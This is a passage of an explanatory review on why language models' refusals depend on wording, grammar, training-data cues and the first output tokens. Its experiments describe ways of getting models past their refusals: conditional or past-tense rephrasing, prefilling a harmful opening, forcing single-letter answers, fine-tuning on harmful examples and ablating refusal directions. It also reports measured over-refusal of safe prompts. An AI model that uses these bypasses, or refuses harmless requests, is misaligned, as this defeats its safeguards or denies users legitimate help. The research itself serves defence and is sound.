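A conditional may also change what the user is asking for. Someone who asks "If someone wanted to play soccer, what would they need to learn?" would expect a general answer, while someone who says "Teach me to play soccer" would expect a lesson. If a harmful request becomes more general in the same way, a model that responds only to harm could reasonably become more willing to answer. Klerings and colleagues told the rewriting model to preserve the meaning and checked samples for grammatical correctness, but these steps do not guarantee that the requests remained equally harmful.

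In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often rewording a harmful request preserves its intent. They rewrote each of 370 requests in four ways: as a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. A judge model found that the first three preserved the intent in 92–94% of cases, and the indirect questions in 82%.

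They then collected one reply per prompt from five models, with randomness turned off as far as possible:

| Model | Refused, original | Refused, indirect | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.2% | 85.4% | 7.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 87.6% | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 70.5% | 15.1% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 61.6% | 14.9% | 7.3% |
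| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.3% | 85.7% | 18.9% | 6.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro refused the indirect questions less often than the originals, yet it gave half as many harmful answers to them. Many of the indirect questions evidently had a harmless answer, and refusing those less often is not a failure. These results do not contradict those of Klerings and colleagues, who counted only harmful replies, but they show that the conditional does not always have a large effect.

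Surface form still affected individual requests, and changing it could push a model either toward refusal or away from it. Of the requests that received a safe reply in their original form, 5–13% received a harmful one in at least one other form. Random variation is an unlikely explanation, because no safe reply became harmful when Zhou and colleagues repeated the original prompts five times in two of the models. The same kinds of rewording also made models newly refuse 6–18% of XSTest's safe prompts.

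### Sentence patterns that override meaning

Models can also learn to associate a sentence pattern with a topic. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, call such a pattern a syntactic template, meaning a sequence of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. In their main example, a model correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is located, and gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template but no meaning.

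In a controlled test, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on facts from several domains, such as countries and music genres, always using a separate template for each domain. The models were then about 90% accurate on familiar combinations of domain and template, even when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites. Accuracy fell to between 40% and 56% when the researchers used another domain's template. It was only 13–24% when random words filled the correct template, so the models needed more than the right parts of speech. The Paris example is therefore more extreme than the usual result.

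Shaib and colleagues also tested whether templates affect refusal. OLMo 2 7B refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. When they put a sentence from a reasoning exercise before each request, refusals fell to 2.5%. The training examples for such exercises contained no refusals, so the model might have learned to associate their grammar with answering.

The variations on this sentence do not support that explanation well. If the grammatical pattern had caused the fall in refusals, the fall should have persisted with synonyms in place of the original words. Instead, the refusal rate was 36%, close to the original 40%. A paraphrase with different grammar gave almost the same rate, 35%. Most of the effect seems to have depended on the sentence's exact wording, and the sentence also gave the model another task. Templates from a second kind of exercise raised refusals in eight of ten variations. Unfamiliar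 or mismatched sentences can clearly change refusal rates, but this experiment does not isolate the effect of grammar.

### Why vocabulary can matter less than grammar

These results are compatible with the small effect of vocabulary on refusals of harmful requests, because a model's refusals can depend on the form of a request even if they depend little on its individual words. Kwon's harmful prompts differed in vocabulary but were mostly commands, so they could not be used to detect an effect of grammar. Klerings and colleagues changed the grammar while trying to keep the content the same.

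Different measurements also make the contrast look larger than it is. Kwon's comparison and the synonym test by Zhang and colleagues found differences of at most 10 percentage points in how often models refused harmful prompts. The comparable figure is the 24-point increase in Gemma's single replies, not the best-of-ten increases of up to 71 points. Even this comparison is rough because the studies used different models.

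Some changes of wording also change the kind of help requested. In 57 of the harmless prompts that Zhang and colleagues studied, the most influential part was a phrase, such as "what steps", rather than a single word. Deleting the phrase reduced refusals by 4 to 50 points, depending on the model. The researchers note that this changes the request, since a prompt without "what steps" may no longer ask for a procedure. In another test, they added words for literary styles to the end of harmful prompts. This reduced refusals by Qwen3.5-4B by 19 points compared with adding neutral words, and the model wrote its answers in the style named.

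Vocabulary may matter more when a request's grammar is less direct. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that past-tense questions bypassed refusals less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content than for fraud and hacking. The researchers suggest that requests in the first group contain more telling words, which are often enough to trigger a refusal. If so, an alarming word could make little difference to a harmful command, which the model would refuse anyway, but determine whether the model refuses the same request phrased as a question about the past.

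## How safety training data ties refusal to wording

A model could learn its sensitivity to vocabulary and grammar from safety training. Fine-tuning rewards the model for refusing each harmful example, but the example doesn't indicate which property of the prompt should cause the refusal. If all the harmful examples also share a harmless feature, such as opening with "Can you help me", the model can fit the data equally well by responding to the harm or to the opening.

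### How a model learns a shortcut

Suppose that a model's log odds of refusal depend on two properties of a prompt:

$$z = w_h h + w_c c + b.$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the prompt is harmful, $c$ is 1 if it contains the harmless cue, and both are otherwise 0. Training adjusts the weights $w_h$ and $w_c$ according to the gradient of the loss. If $p$ is the model's probability of refusing an example and $y$ is 1 when the training reply is a refusal, the gradients are

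$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_h} = \sum (p - y)\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c} = \sum (p - y)\,c.$$

When harm and the cue always occur together, $h = c$ in every example, so both weights change by the same amount. Training might end with both at 4 and $b$ at −4. Harmful prompts with the cue then score +4, a 98% chance of refusal, and harmless prompts without it score −4, a 2% chance. The model performs almost perfectly on its training data, but it would have a 50% chance of refusing either a harmless prompt with the cue or a harmful prompt without it.

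Harmless examples that contain the cue break this tie because they lower $w_c$ without changing $w_h$. Harmless examples without the cue can't break it, however many there are, because their $h$ and $c$ are both 0 and they affect only $b$.

Real prompts do not divide so neatly into harm and cue, but researchers can measure how far training on one prompt affects another. Training a model to refuse prompt $x$ changes its probability of refusing prompt $x'$ roughly in proportion to their similarity $K$:

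$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x).$$

Two prompts have a high $K$ if the same changes to the weights affect the model's output on both. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, tracked $K$ during safety fine-tuning and found that it stayed high between toxic prompts and harmless lookalikes, so refusals of both rose together. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B learned to refuse more than 90% of toxic prompts, but also refused over 20% of the lookalikes. In a smaller Qwen model, the probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% for part of training. $K$ does not show whether two prompts are similar because of their vocabulary, grammar or subject.

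### Harmful prompts with the harm removed

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call such harmless cues "refusal triggers" in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. In one example, a user asks for help with a testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training also pairs the refusal with making a video, endorsing a product and the words "Can you help me".

To find out whether models learn these associations, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful training prompts and keep the rest. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one to retrieve the documents "legally and securely". GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless version so that it was less and less like the original. The researchers tested an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which refuses very little, before and after safety fine-tuning:

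| Harmless version of the training prompt | Refused before training | Refused after mixed training | Refused after training on refusals alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Same content in other words | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

The last column is weak evidence about what triggers refusal, because a model trained only on refusals can refuse everything. This model refused nearly every version, including those least like the training prompts.

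Mixed training, which added harmless prompts with ordinary answers, is more informative. Rewording the prompts without changing their content made almost no difference, and refusals fell substantially only when details were removed. The model therefore seems to have learned a shortcut that is only partly one of surface form, tying refusal more to what the prompts were about, such as offices and filing cabinets, than to their exact wording.

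The 71% figure is also weaker evidence for triggers than it looks. When Xue and colleagues used Alpaca for the harmless examples, the same model also refused 96% of school maths problems, which have almost nothing in common with harmful requests, so much of its over-refusal must have been indiscriminate. The fall from 71% to 45% is better evidence because it compares versions of the same prompts.

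### A few matched examples against many generic ones

The toy model predicts that harmless examples will help most if they contain the cues. Xue and colleagues tested this by replacing about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 made from the harmful prompts themselves:

| Test | Before safety training | Generic examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
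| Maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Alarming harmless prompts refused (OR-Bench-Hard) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (SorryBench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal, at some cost in safety. The toy model predicts this cost too, because a harmful prompt loses the support of the cue until $w_h$ grows enough to replace it. The cost was larger when the researchers used reinforcement learning, where the share of SorryBench requests answered was 25.3% with matched examples and 8.2% with generic ones. (They counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer, so some of these replies may have been harmless.)

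Xue and colleagues' figures show that, with their method, this model refused more often than it did before safety training on all five collections of harmless prompts they tested. This contradicts their statement that the method brings refusals below that earlier level.

The comparison changes the number of examples as well as their content, but another experiment mostly avoids this problem. When the researchers replaced the matched examples with looser rewrites, refusals of Koala requests rose from 21% to 55%, and to 60% with the loosest rewrites. Answers to SorryBench requests fell to about 4%. So how closely the harmless examples resemble the harmful ones does matter.

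### A single opening word

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, found that a query's first word could be a cue for refusal in VLGuard, a safety dataset for models that answer questions about images. The word "share" opened queries only in the unsafe part of the data, where every reply was a refusal. A common question word opened more than 80% of the safe queries.

After fine-tuning on this data, LLaVA-1.5 7B refused 4.5% of harmless queries. When the researchers reworded the queries to begin with "share", it refused 91.8%. The original model refused 0.4% with either wording, so the fine-tuning must have created the association between "share" and refusal. Hiding only the word "share" from the fine-tuned model also made it less likely to refuse. Conversely, the model was more likely to answer harmful queries that began with the common question word.

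### Grammar in the training data

Klerings and colleagues looked for a similar imbalance that might explain the effects of grammar on refusal. They classified the last sentence of each English prompt in the training data for Olmo 3, Apertus and Tulu 3 as a command or a question. Commands made up 59–87% of these sentences, depending on the model and training stage, and 96–97% of the sentences were in the active voice.

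These counts do not explain the effect by themselves. They cover all the training prompts, most of which are harmless, and the safety portions of the Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 data are more evenly balanced between commands and questions. If commands are more common among harmless prompts than harmful ones, a model that learns shortcuts should associate commands with answering. Yet models refuse harmful commands more reliably than harmful questions. The counts also leave out conditionals, the form in which models most often answered harmful requests.

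Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, showed that models learn to associate a style with answering. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless requests that all asked for a list, or all asked for a poem. The model became more likely to answer harmful requests that used the same style. Adding a small number of refusals in that style to the training data preserved the model's safety better than adding refusals in other styles.

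Klerings and colleagues tested the role of grammar more directly by training a model themselves. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on a tenth of the Tulu 3 data, of which 1% were safety examples. In one run, the harmful prompts were all commands, and in another, a language model had rewritten them in varied grammar. A third run had no safety examples. These are the shares of harmful requests that received at least one harmful answer in ten attempts:

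| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Commands only | Varied grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |
| Noun phrase | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

Refusals learned from commands carried over partly to questions but hardly at all to conditionals. When the harmful training requests varied in grammar, harmful answers to conditionals fell from 85% to 8%, and the average over all eight forms fell from 41% to 12%. However, harmful answers to commands rose from 0% to 23%. Klerings and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training data contained fewer harmful commands and because most of the harmless data still consisted of commands, which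 the model learned to obey. The second reason would be the same effect that Xiao and colleagues found for lists and poems.

The model trained without safety examples already gave harmful answers to 90% of the conditionals and only 38% of the commands, so safety data cannot have created the whole gap between the forms. The commands-only data removed harmful answers from some forms and left them in others. Fewer harmful answers also do not prove that the model trained on varied grammar is better at recognising harm, since a model that refused more of everything would also give fewer harmful answers.

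### Stock phrases in the replies

The replies in safety data are even more uniform than the prompts. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* reports that half of Llama 3 8B's replies to 1,000 harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information". On ordinary prompts, the most common opening appeared in about 1% of replies.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested how this uniformity affects over-refusal. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful prompts. The prompts stayed the same, but the replies to the harmful ones varied. A typical reply begins with a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that") and goes on to explain why the request is dangerous or illegal. Some models saw only one of these parts, and others saw them in a different order or with different wording. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

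| Reply to harmful prompts in training | XSTest safe prompts answered | AdvBench answered | MaliciousInstruct answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| One of 15 refusals, then reason | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
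| Reason that names the request | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Leaving the stock refusal out of the training data nearly doubled the share of safe prompts that the model answered, with little change on harmful ones. A model trained on reasons alone still declines harmful requests, but does so by explaining the danger. Cutting the reasons to a single sentence preserved most of the benefit, so reply length is not the cause.

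The polite opening had almost the same effect as the stock refusal, although it doesn't hint at refusal. It appeared only in replies to harmful prompts, so the model could learn to produce it whenever a prompt resembled those. This suggests that the problem comes more from using a fixed opening than from the words of refusal. To produce a fixed opening, a model only has to decide whether to use it, and any cue that separates the harmful training prompts from the rest is enough for that decision. By contrast, a reason that names the request depends on what the user asked.

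*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* supports this explanation. Models learned to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal in roughly 100 training steps, about as fast as they learned to answer with a fixed, unrelated sentence. They did not learn in this way to reproduce replies written for each prompt. But fixed refusals need not cause heavy over-refusal, since the study's model that learned one refused few of XSTest's safe prompts. Kim and Kim also counted evasive answers as refusals, which raises their refusal rates.

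Their most precise experiment tested the effect of individual words. They trained five models on the same harmful prompts, with a reason as the reply to each. For each model, they chose a different word ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot") and added a stock refusal only to the replies to prompts containing that word. They then tested every model on 50 harmless questions per word. On questions containing its own word, each model's answer rate was 6 to 17 percentage points lower than the average of the other four. With 50 questions per word, the smallest of these gaps could be due to chance, but all five are in the same direction. Because the models were trained on identical prompts, the association between word and refusal must have come from the replies.

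### Regularities in machine-written prompts

Cues of this kind are easy to introduce when a language model writes the harmful prompts, as with AdvBench. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) reports that AdvBench's creators generated it with Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, a model without safety training. Golchin and Wetter found that more than 45% of its prompts are nearly identical to another prompt in the set. HarmBench has far fewer near-duplicates, but at a looser threshold 16% of its prompts still count as duplicates, compared with 3.5% in an equally large sample of maths problems.

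Training the prompt generator with reinforcement learning can make this worse. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that such training makes models better at writing prompts that elicit harmful replies, but also makes those prompts very similar to one another.

Removing duplicates would not solve the problem. *AgentDrift* (2026) describes a synthetic collection of 7,036 texts with hidden instructions meant to hijack AI agents. Although 99.7% of the texts are unique, 28.9% mention an address at the same invented internet domain, so a detector trained on them could learn to rely on the domain name. The collection does avoid a more obvious shortcut, because suspicious keywords are more common in its harmless lookalikes than in its successful attacks.

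The wording of replies can also be tied to their safety labels. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined the training data of guard models, which classify other models' replies as harmful or harmless. Developers often collect the harmless replies from models that refuse and the harmful ones from models that do not. Refusal phrases therefore appear almost only in replies labelled harmless, and a guard can classify a harmful reply as harmless because it contains one.

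Such regularities make it more likely that a model will learn shortcuts like those Chen and colleagues found, but finding the regularities in a dataset does not show that a chat model has learned the shortcuts. AdvBench and HarmBench are mainly test collections, and developers may train on more varied prompts.

### From small experiments to full-scale training

These researchers changed the training data and then measured refusal, so their results are causal evidence that training data can tie refusal to a word, a subject or a grammatical form. Because the experiments were small, it is harder to establish how much of the over-refusal in released models arises this way. Kim and Kim used 256 harmful prompts, whereas the developers of Olmo 3 used about 90,000 safety prompts for fine-tuning alone. A larger collection might contain enough variety to break most of the ties, or it might repeat the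 same cues thousands of times.

Some evidence suggests that scale alone does not solve the problem. Kim and Kim found the same pattern in models with up to 72 billion parameters and with up to 2,048 harmful prompts. Klerings and colleagues also tested Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 after each stage of the developers' own training. The gap between grammatical forms was already there after fine-tuning. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning then narrowed it for some forms and widened it for others.

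The decisive test would be to repeat a model's training with one cue removed, but for most released models, nobody outside the company can do this. Kim and Kim compared the official chat versions of their four models and found that refusal varied widely. Mistral's version complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. They could not determine why because they did not have access to the training data.

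## Safety training concentrated in the first output tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few output tokens, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. They studied the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, whose refusals are very uniform. On a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2's chat version began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

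### Measuring the change token by token

To see where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model. At position $k$ of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, both models receive the same earlier text and predict the next token. The KL divergence between their predictions is

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

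where $v$ runs over every possible token. If the two models make the same prediction, $D_k$ is zero.

The researchers calculated this divergence on harmful replies. The chat models seldom write such replies, so the researchers generated them with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful reply is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

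The probability of a whole harmful reply $h$ is a product of two factors:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Suppose a base model starts a harmful reply with probability 0.5 and, once started, completes it with probability 0.8, for an overall probability of 0.4. If training lowers only the probability of starting, to 0.001, the overall probability falls to 0.0008. The model will do very well on ordinary safety tests, where it writes its own opening, but if the harmful opening is supplied for it, it will still complete the reply with probability 0.8.

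Qi and colleagues tested the second factor by writing the start of the reply themselves. When Llama 2's chat version wrote its own opening, it gave harmful replies to none of the 330 instructions. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful reply, it gave harmful replies to 42% of the instructions, and supplying 40 tokens raised this only to 57%.

### Starting a base model on a refusal

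The opposite experiment used the base models. Qi and colleagues supplied the first words of a refusal and let the model continue. These are the shares of harmful instructions that received a harmful reply:

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B, base | Gemma 7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Once a response opens with a refusal, a base model can continue it without recognising harm, because it learned in pretraining that someone who apologises and says "I cannot" rarely goes on to provide what was asked for. Safety training can therefore produce complete refusals by teaching the model only the opening and when to use it.

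### Why later tokens change so little

Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training process, which does not reward safe behaviour beyond the first few tokens. Fine-tuning contains no examples of recovery, because people who write example replies do not begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model writes itself, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that training could penalise.

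Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on gradients. A model gives each possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has score $z$ and probability $p$, the gradient of the usual training loss with respect to that score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - 1.$$

A base model might give the first token of a refusal a probability of $p = 0.01$, so training pushes that token's score up with a strength of 0.99. A few words into the refusal, the next token may be so predictable that $p = 0.95$, and the strength is only 0.05.

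Lyu and colleagues measured these probabilities in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and found that they rose sharply after the first few tokens, then levelled off. But the researchers count values of around 0.5 as high, while their proof assumes probabilities close to 1. At 0.5, later tokens still receive about half the maximum push. The proof also covers only the start of training, so this mechanism probably explains only part of the concentration.

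*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another reason. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that affect them receive gradients from many terms of the loss. This should apply to any training on text, not just safety training, and some evidence suggests it does. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with versions trained on maths problems with reinforcement learning. There too, the divergence peaked within the first two tokens and stayed small afterwards.

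### Two remedies

Qi and colleagues' first remedy was to add examples that safety training had lacked, in which the model starts a harmful reply and then refuses. They took 256 harmful prompts, each with a harmful reply and a refusal, and fine-tuned Llama 2's chat version to produce the refusal. The refusal came first half the time and otherwise followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful reply. They also included ordinary prompts, paired with the model's original answers, to preserve its other behaviour.

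This raised the divergence from the base model at later positions. For replies made to start with five tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful replies fell from 42% to 2.8%. For those made to start with 40 tokens, it fell from 57% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The protection has a limited range, though. *Any-Depth Alignment* used AdvBench prompts to test a version of Gemma 2 9B with the same kind of training. After 500 tokens of a harmful reply, the model refused 58% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the ordinary model.

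The second remedy protects the opening during later fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2's chat version on 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after just six training steps, and the first tokens changed most. They therefore multiplied the gradient at each token $y_t$ by a weight

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\big(\beta_t\,[\log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\theta}(y_t)]\big),$$

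where $\pi_{\theta}$ is the model in training and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start, the two models are identical and $w_t = 1$. As the new model makes $y_t$ more probable than the original did, the weight shrinks, and a large $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. Suppose training has made a token 100 times as probable. With $\beta_t = 2$, the setting for the second to fifth tokens, the weight is about 0.0002, so learning has practically stopped. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, the setting for everything after the fifth token, it is still 0.77.

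Holding the first five output tokens roughly in place during fine-tuning was evidently enough to preserve most refusals. After training on the harmful examples, the rate of harmful replies was 4.6% with this constraint and 88.9% without it. After ordinary training to summarise conversations, Llama 2 gave harmful replies 3.2% of the time with the constraint and 23.4% without it, and the constrained model's summaries scored nearly as well.

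### The opening as an input to refusal

The model predicts each new word from the prompt and the words it has already written. Whether it refuses therefore depends partly on how its response begins, and the wording of that opening can affect refusal for reasons unrelated to harm.

Wang and colleagues tested this with the base version of Olmo 3 7B and the prompts in XSTest. When they started the reply with an apology, the model refused safe and unsafe requests alike. With an opening that their search had selected for improving maths answers, the model refused more selectively, much like the finished chat versions of Olmo 3, and gave harmful replies to 0.2% of the unsafe prompts. With a second opening, which used the same word but different punctuation and spacing, the rate of harmful replies was 42.4%.

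Such a small change to the opening does not affect whether a request is harmful. The researchers attribute the effect to the kinds of text in which each opening appeared during training. To test this idea on mathematics, they replaced a word that often opened worked reasoning in the training data with "chicken" throughout. After training on the edited data, starting a reply with "chicken" led to correct answers on 37.2% of problems, compared with 2.4% after training on the original data. They did not repeat the edit for refusal. Their comparison of internal states does not explain the safety result either, because both versions of the opening made the activations more similar to those for reasoning text.

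A prompt can also influence the opening by specifying the answer's format. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When they removed the answer options, Llama 3.1 8B refused about 10% of the time. With the options included, it almost never refused, even on questions it usually refused without them.

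The instruction to answer with a single letter mattered more than the options. For questions that the model usually refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form, the probability that its response began with "I", its usual first word of refusal, was about 0.5 when the prompt included the options without this instruction. Adding the instruction lowered the probability to about 0.05.

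Activations on the multiple-choice versions were also less aligned with the refusal direction. At layer 11, their cosine similarity with it was about 0.035, compared with 0.11–0.12 for the open versions of the same questions and 0.03 for harmless prompts. When the researchers ablated the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters, the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads in the same layers had little effect. Competition from the answer letter therefore explains some of the missing refusals, but probably not most of them. In Qwen3 8B, ablating the heads did not bring refusals back at all.

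As with conditionals, changing the form may also make the request less harmful, since a single-letter answer reveals much less than a written explanation.

### Why a strong harm signal can go unused

A model may comply when the start of its reply is written for it, even though it has detected the harm in the prompt. Kwon studied this in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the harm signal at the prompt's tokens is the same whether the reply starts as a refusal or an answer.

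When its response was made to begin with an agreeable opening, the model refused 3% of harmful prompts, down from 100%. For the prompts it now answered, the average harm-probe score at the end of the prompt was 0.975. The opening could not have lowered this score because it comes after the prompt, but the high score shows that the model did not comply because of a weak harm signal.

Kwon then added the harm direction to the activations during the reply, to see where a stronger signal would bring refusals back. The first half of the reply comprised the supplied opening and about seven tokens that the model wrote itself:

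| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Whole reply | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| First position only | 9% |

Refusal depended mainly on adding the direction to the tokens of the supplied opening. When Kwon added it only to tokens that the model had written, the model refused at most 3% of the prompts.

Some of the restored refusals may come from disturbing the model in general rather than from the harm direction itself. In a similar run, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals and random directions restored 14% on average, but individual random directions ranged from 0% to 60%. In another intervention, Kwon computed the average difference between the model's activations when it refuses and when it complies, and added it over the first half of the reply. The model then refused 74% of harmful prompts not used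 to compute the difference, compared with none for a random direction.

These results don't show whether the supplied opening prevents refusal by suppressing a safety mechanism or whether the model is just continuing the text. Kwon tested this by blocking attention from the early part of the reply to the opening. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, while blocking an equal amount of attention to other tokens resulted in a refusal rate of 1%.

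Kwon repeated the test on the base version of the model, which has no safety training to suppress. Blocking attention to the opening still reduced harmful content from 64% to 25% of replies, while an equal block elsewhere left it at 64%. A 7-billion-parameter base model gave similar results. The opening therefore seems to work mainly through ordinary text continuation, rather than by suppressing a safety mechanism that recovers when attention is blocked. Safety training affects what the model writes instead. When the opening's influence weakened, the chat model shifted much more of the freed probability to refusal words than the base model did.

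### Harm becomes readable again at template tokens

The harm signal can also strengthen while the model is writing, as Chua and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. *Any-Depth Alignment* shows that the signal is much easier to detect at some tokens than at others. The study paused replies at various points, inserted the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, and trained linear probes on the activations at those tokens. These probes distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy in several model families, while probes at the last token the model had written did consistently worse. In Llama 3.1 8B, as the reply grew longer, the two kinds of conversation became easier to separate at the template tokens and harder to separate at the last written token.

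The probes may have relied partly on topic or style, because the harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections. A long harmful reply also contains far more evidence of harm than the prompt alone.

Re-inserting the template tokens also made the models refuse more often. After 100 tokens of a harmful reply, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time. With the template tokens inserted again, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. Its weights were the same in both cases, so the model could still recognise the harm and refuse, but it did so reliably only after the tokens that normally precede a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* suggests that safety training ties refusal to these tokens by repeatedly pairing them with refusals.

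### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model's first output tokens belong to its reasoning rather than its answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, 2025) looked for the point at which refusal is determined in four such models. For each prompt, they sampled five passages of reasoning, then five replies following each passage, and scored every reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

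If the outcome were fixed before the reasoning began, replies that shared the same reasoning would vary as much as all the replies to the prompt. They varied less. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation was 0.045 across all replies to a prompt and 0.003 among replies with the same reasoning. In a version of Llama 8B that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, it fell from 0.212 to 0.108. (Some decrease is expected by chance, because five replies tend to vary less than 25, but the one in GPT-OSS is far too large for that.)

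The researchers then chose 32 prompts per model whose outcome varied with the model's reasoning, and had the model regenerate the rest of its response after each sentence of that reasoning. The outcome became fixed gradually in GPT-OSS, but the first sentence often determined it in the imitation-trained Llama. Two first sentences with nearly the same meaning could have opposite effects, one leading to refusal in all 15 continuations and the other to almost full compliance. In most of the published examples, the model refused if the sentence attributed the request to another person and complied if it took up the task directly. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in a Qwen model trained on the same teacher's reasoning.

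Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may teach a model the form of deliberation without its function. But the cause of the difference is uncertain, because GPT-OSS is also larger and was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules. The team found that ablating a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models and with more damage to other abilities.

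In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found something similar inside imitation-trained reasoning models. They derived refusal directions from ordinary chat models of the same families and measured the signal along them at each token. On harmful prompts, the reasoning models' signal roughly matched the chat models' up to the end of the prompt, then dropped sharply at the first reasoning token. Replacing that token with a single safety-related word reduced harmful replies from 37% to 4% in the Llama-based model and from 49% to 20% in a Qwen-based one. Phrases of up to eight tokens brought little or no further improvement.

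The size of the drop doesn't predict how unsafe a model is, though, since the Qwen-based model had the smaller drop but gave more harmful replies. Over-refusal also increased when Yang and colleagues replaced the word with a specially trained one, rising from 13% to 37% on XSTest in the Qwen-based model.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. In poorly aligned reasoning models, including the same Llama- and Qwen-based ones, a "refusal score" stayed high throughout the reasoning and dropped only at the template tokens that end the reasoning. In safer models, it dropped little or not at all. Ablating about 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they lowered the score, cut harmful replies to below 10%.

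The two studies may have measured different things. Yin and colleagues' score came from a probe trained to separate refusals of AdvBench prompts from ordinary replies to harmless prompts, so it could reflect harm in the conversation as much as an upcoming refusal. If so, the models still represented the harm while they reasoned, but the refusal signal that Yang and colleagues measured had already collapsed. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

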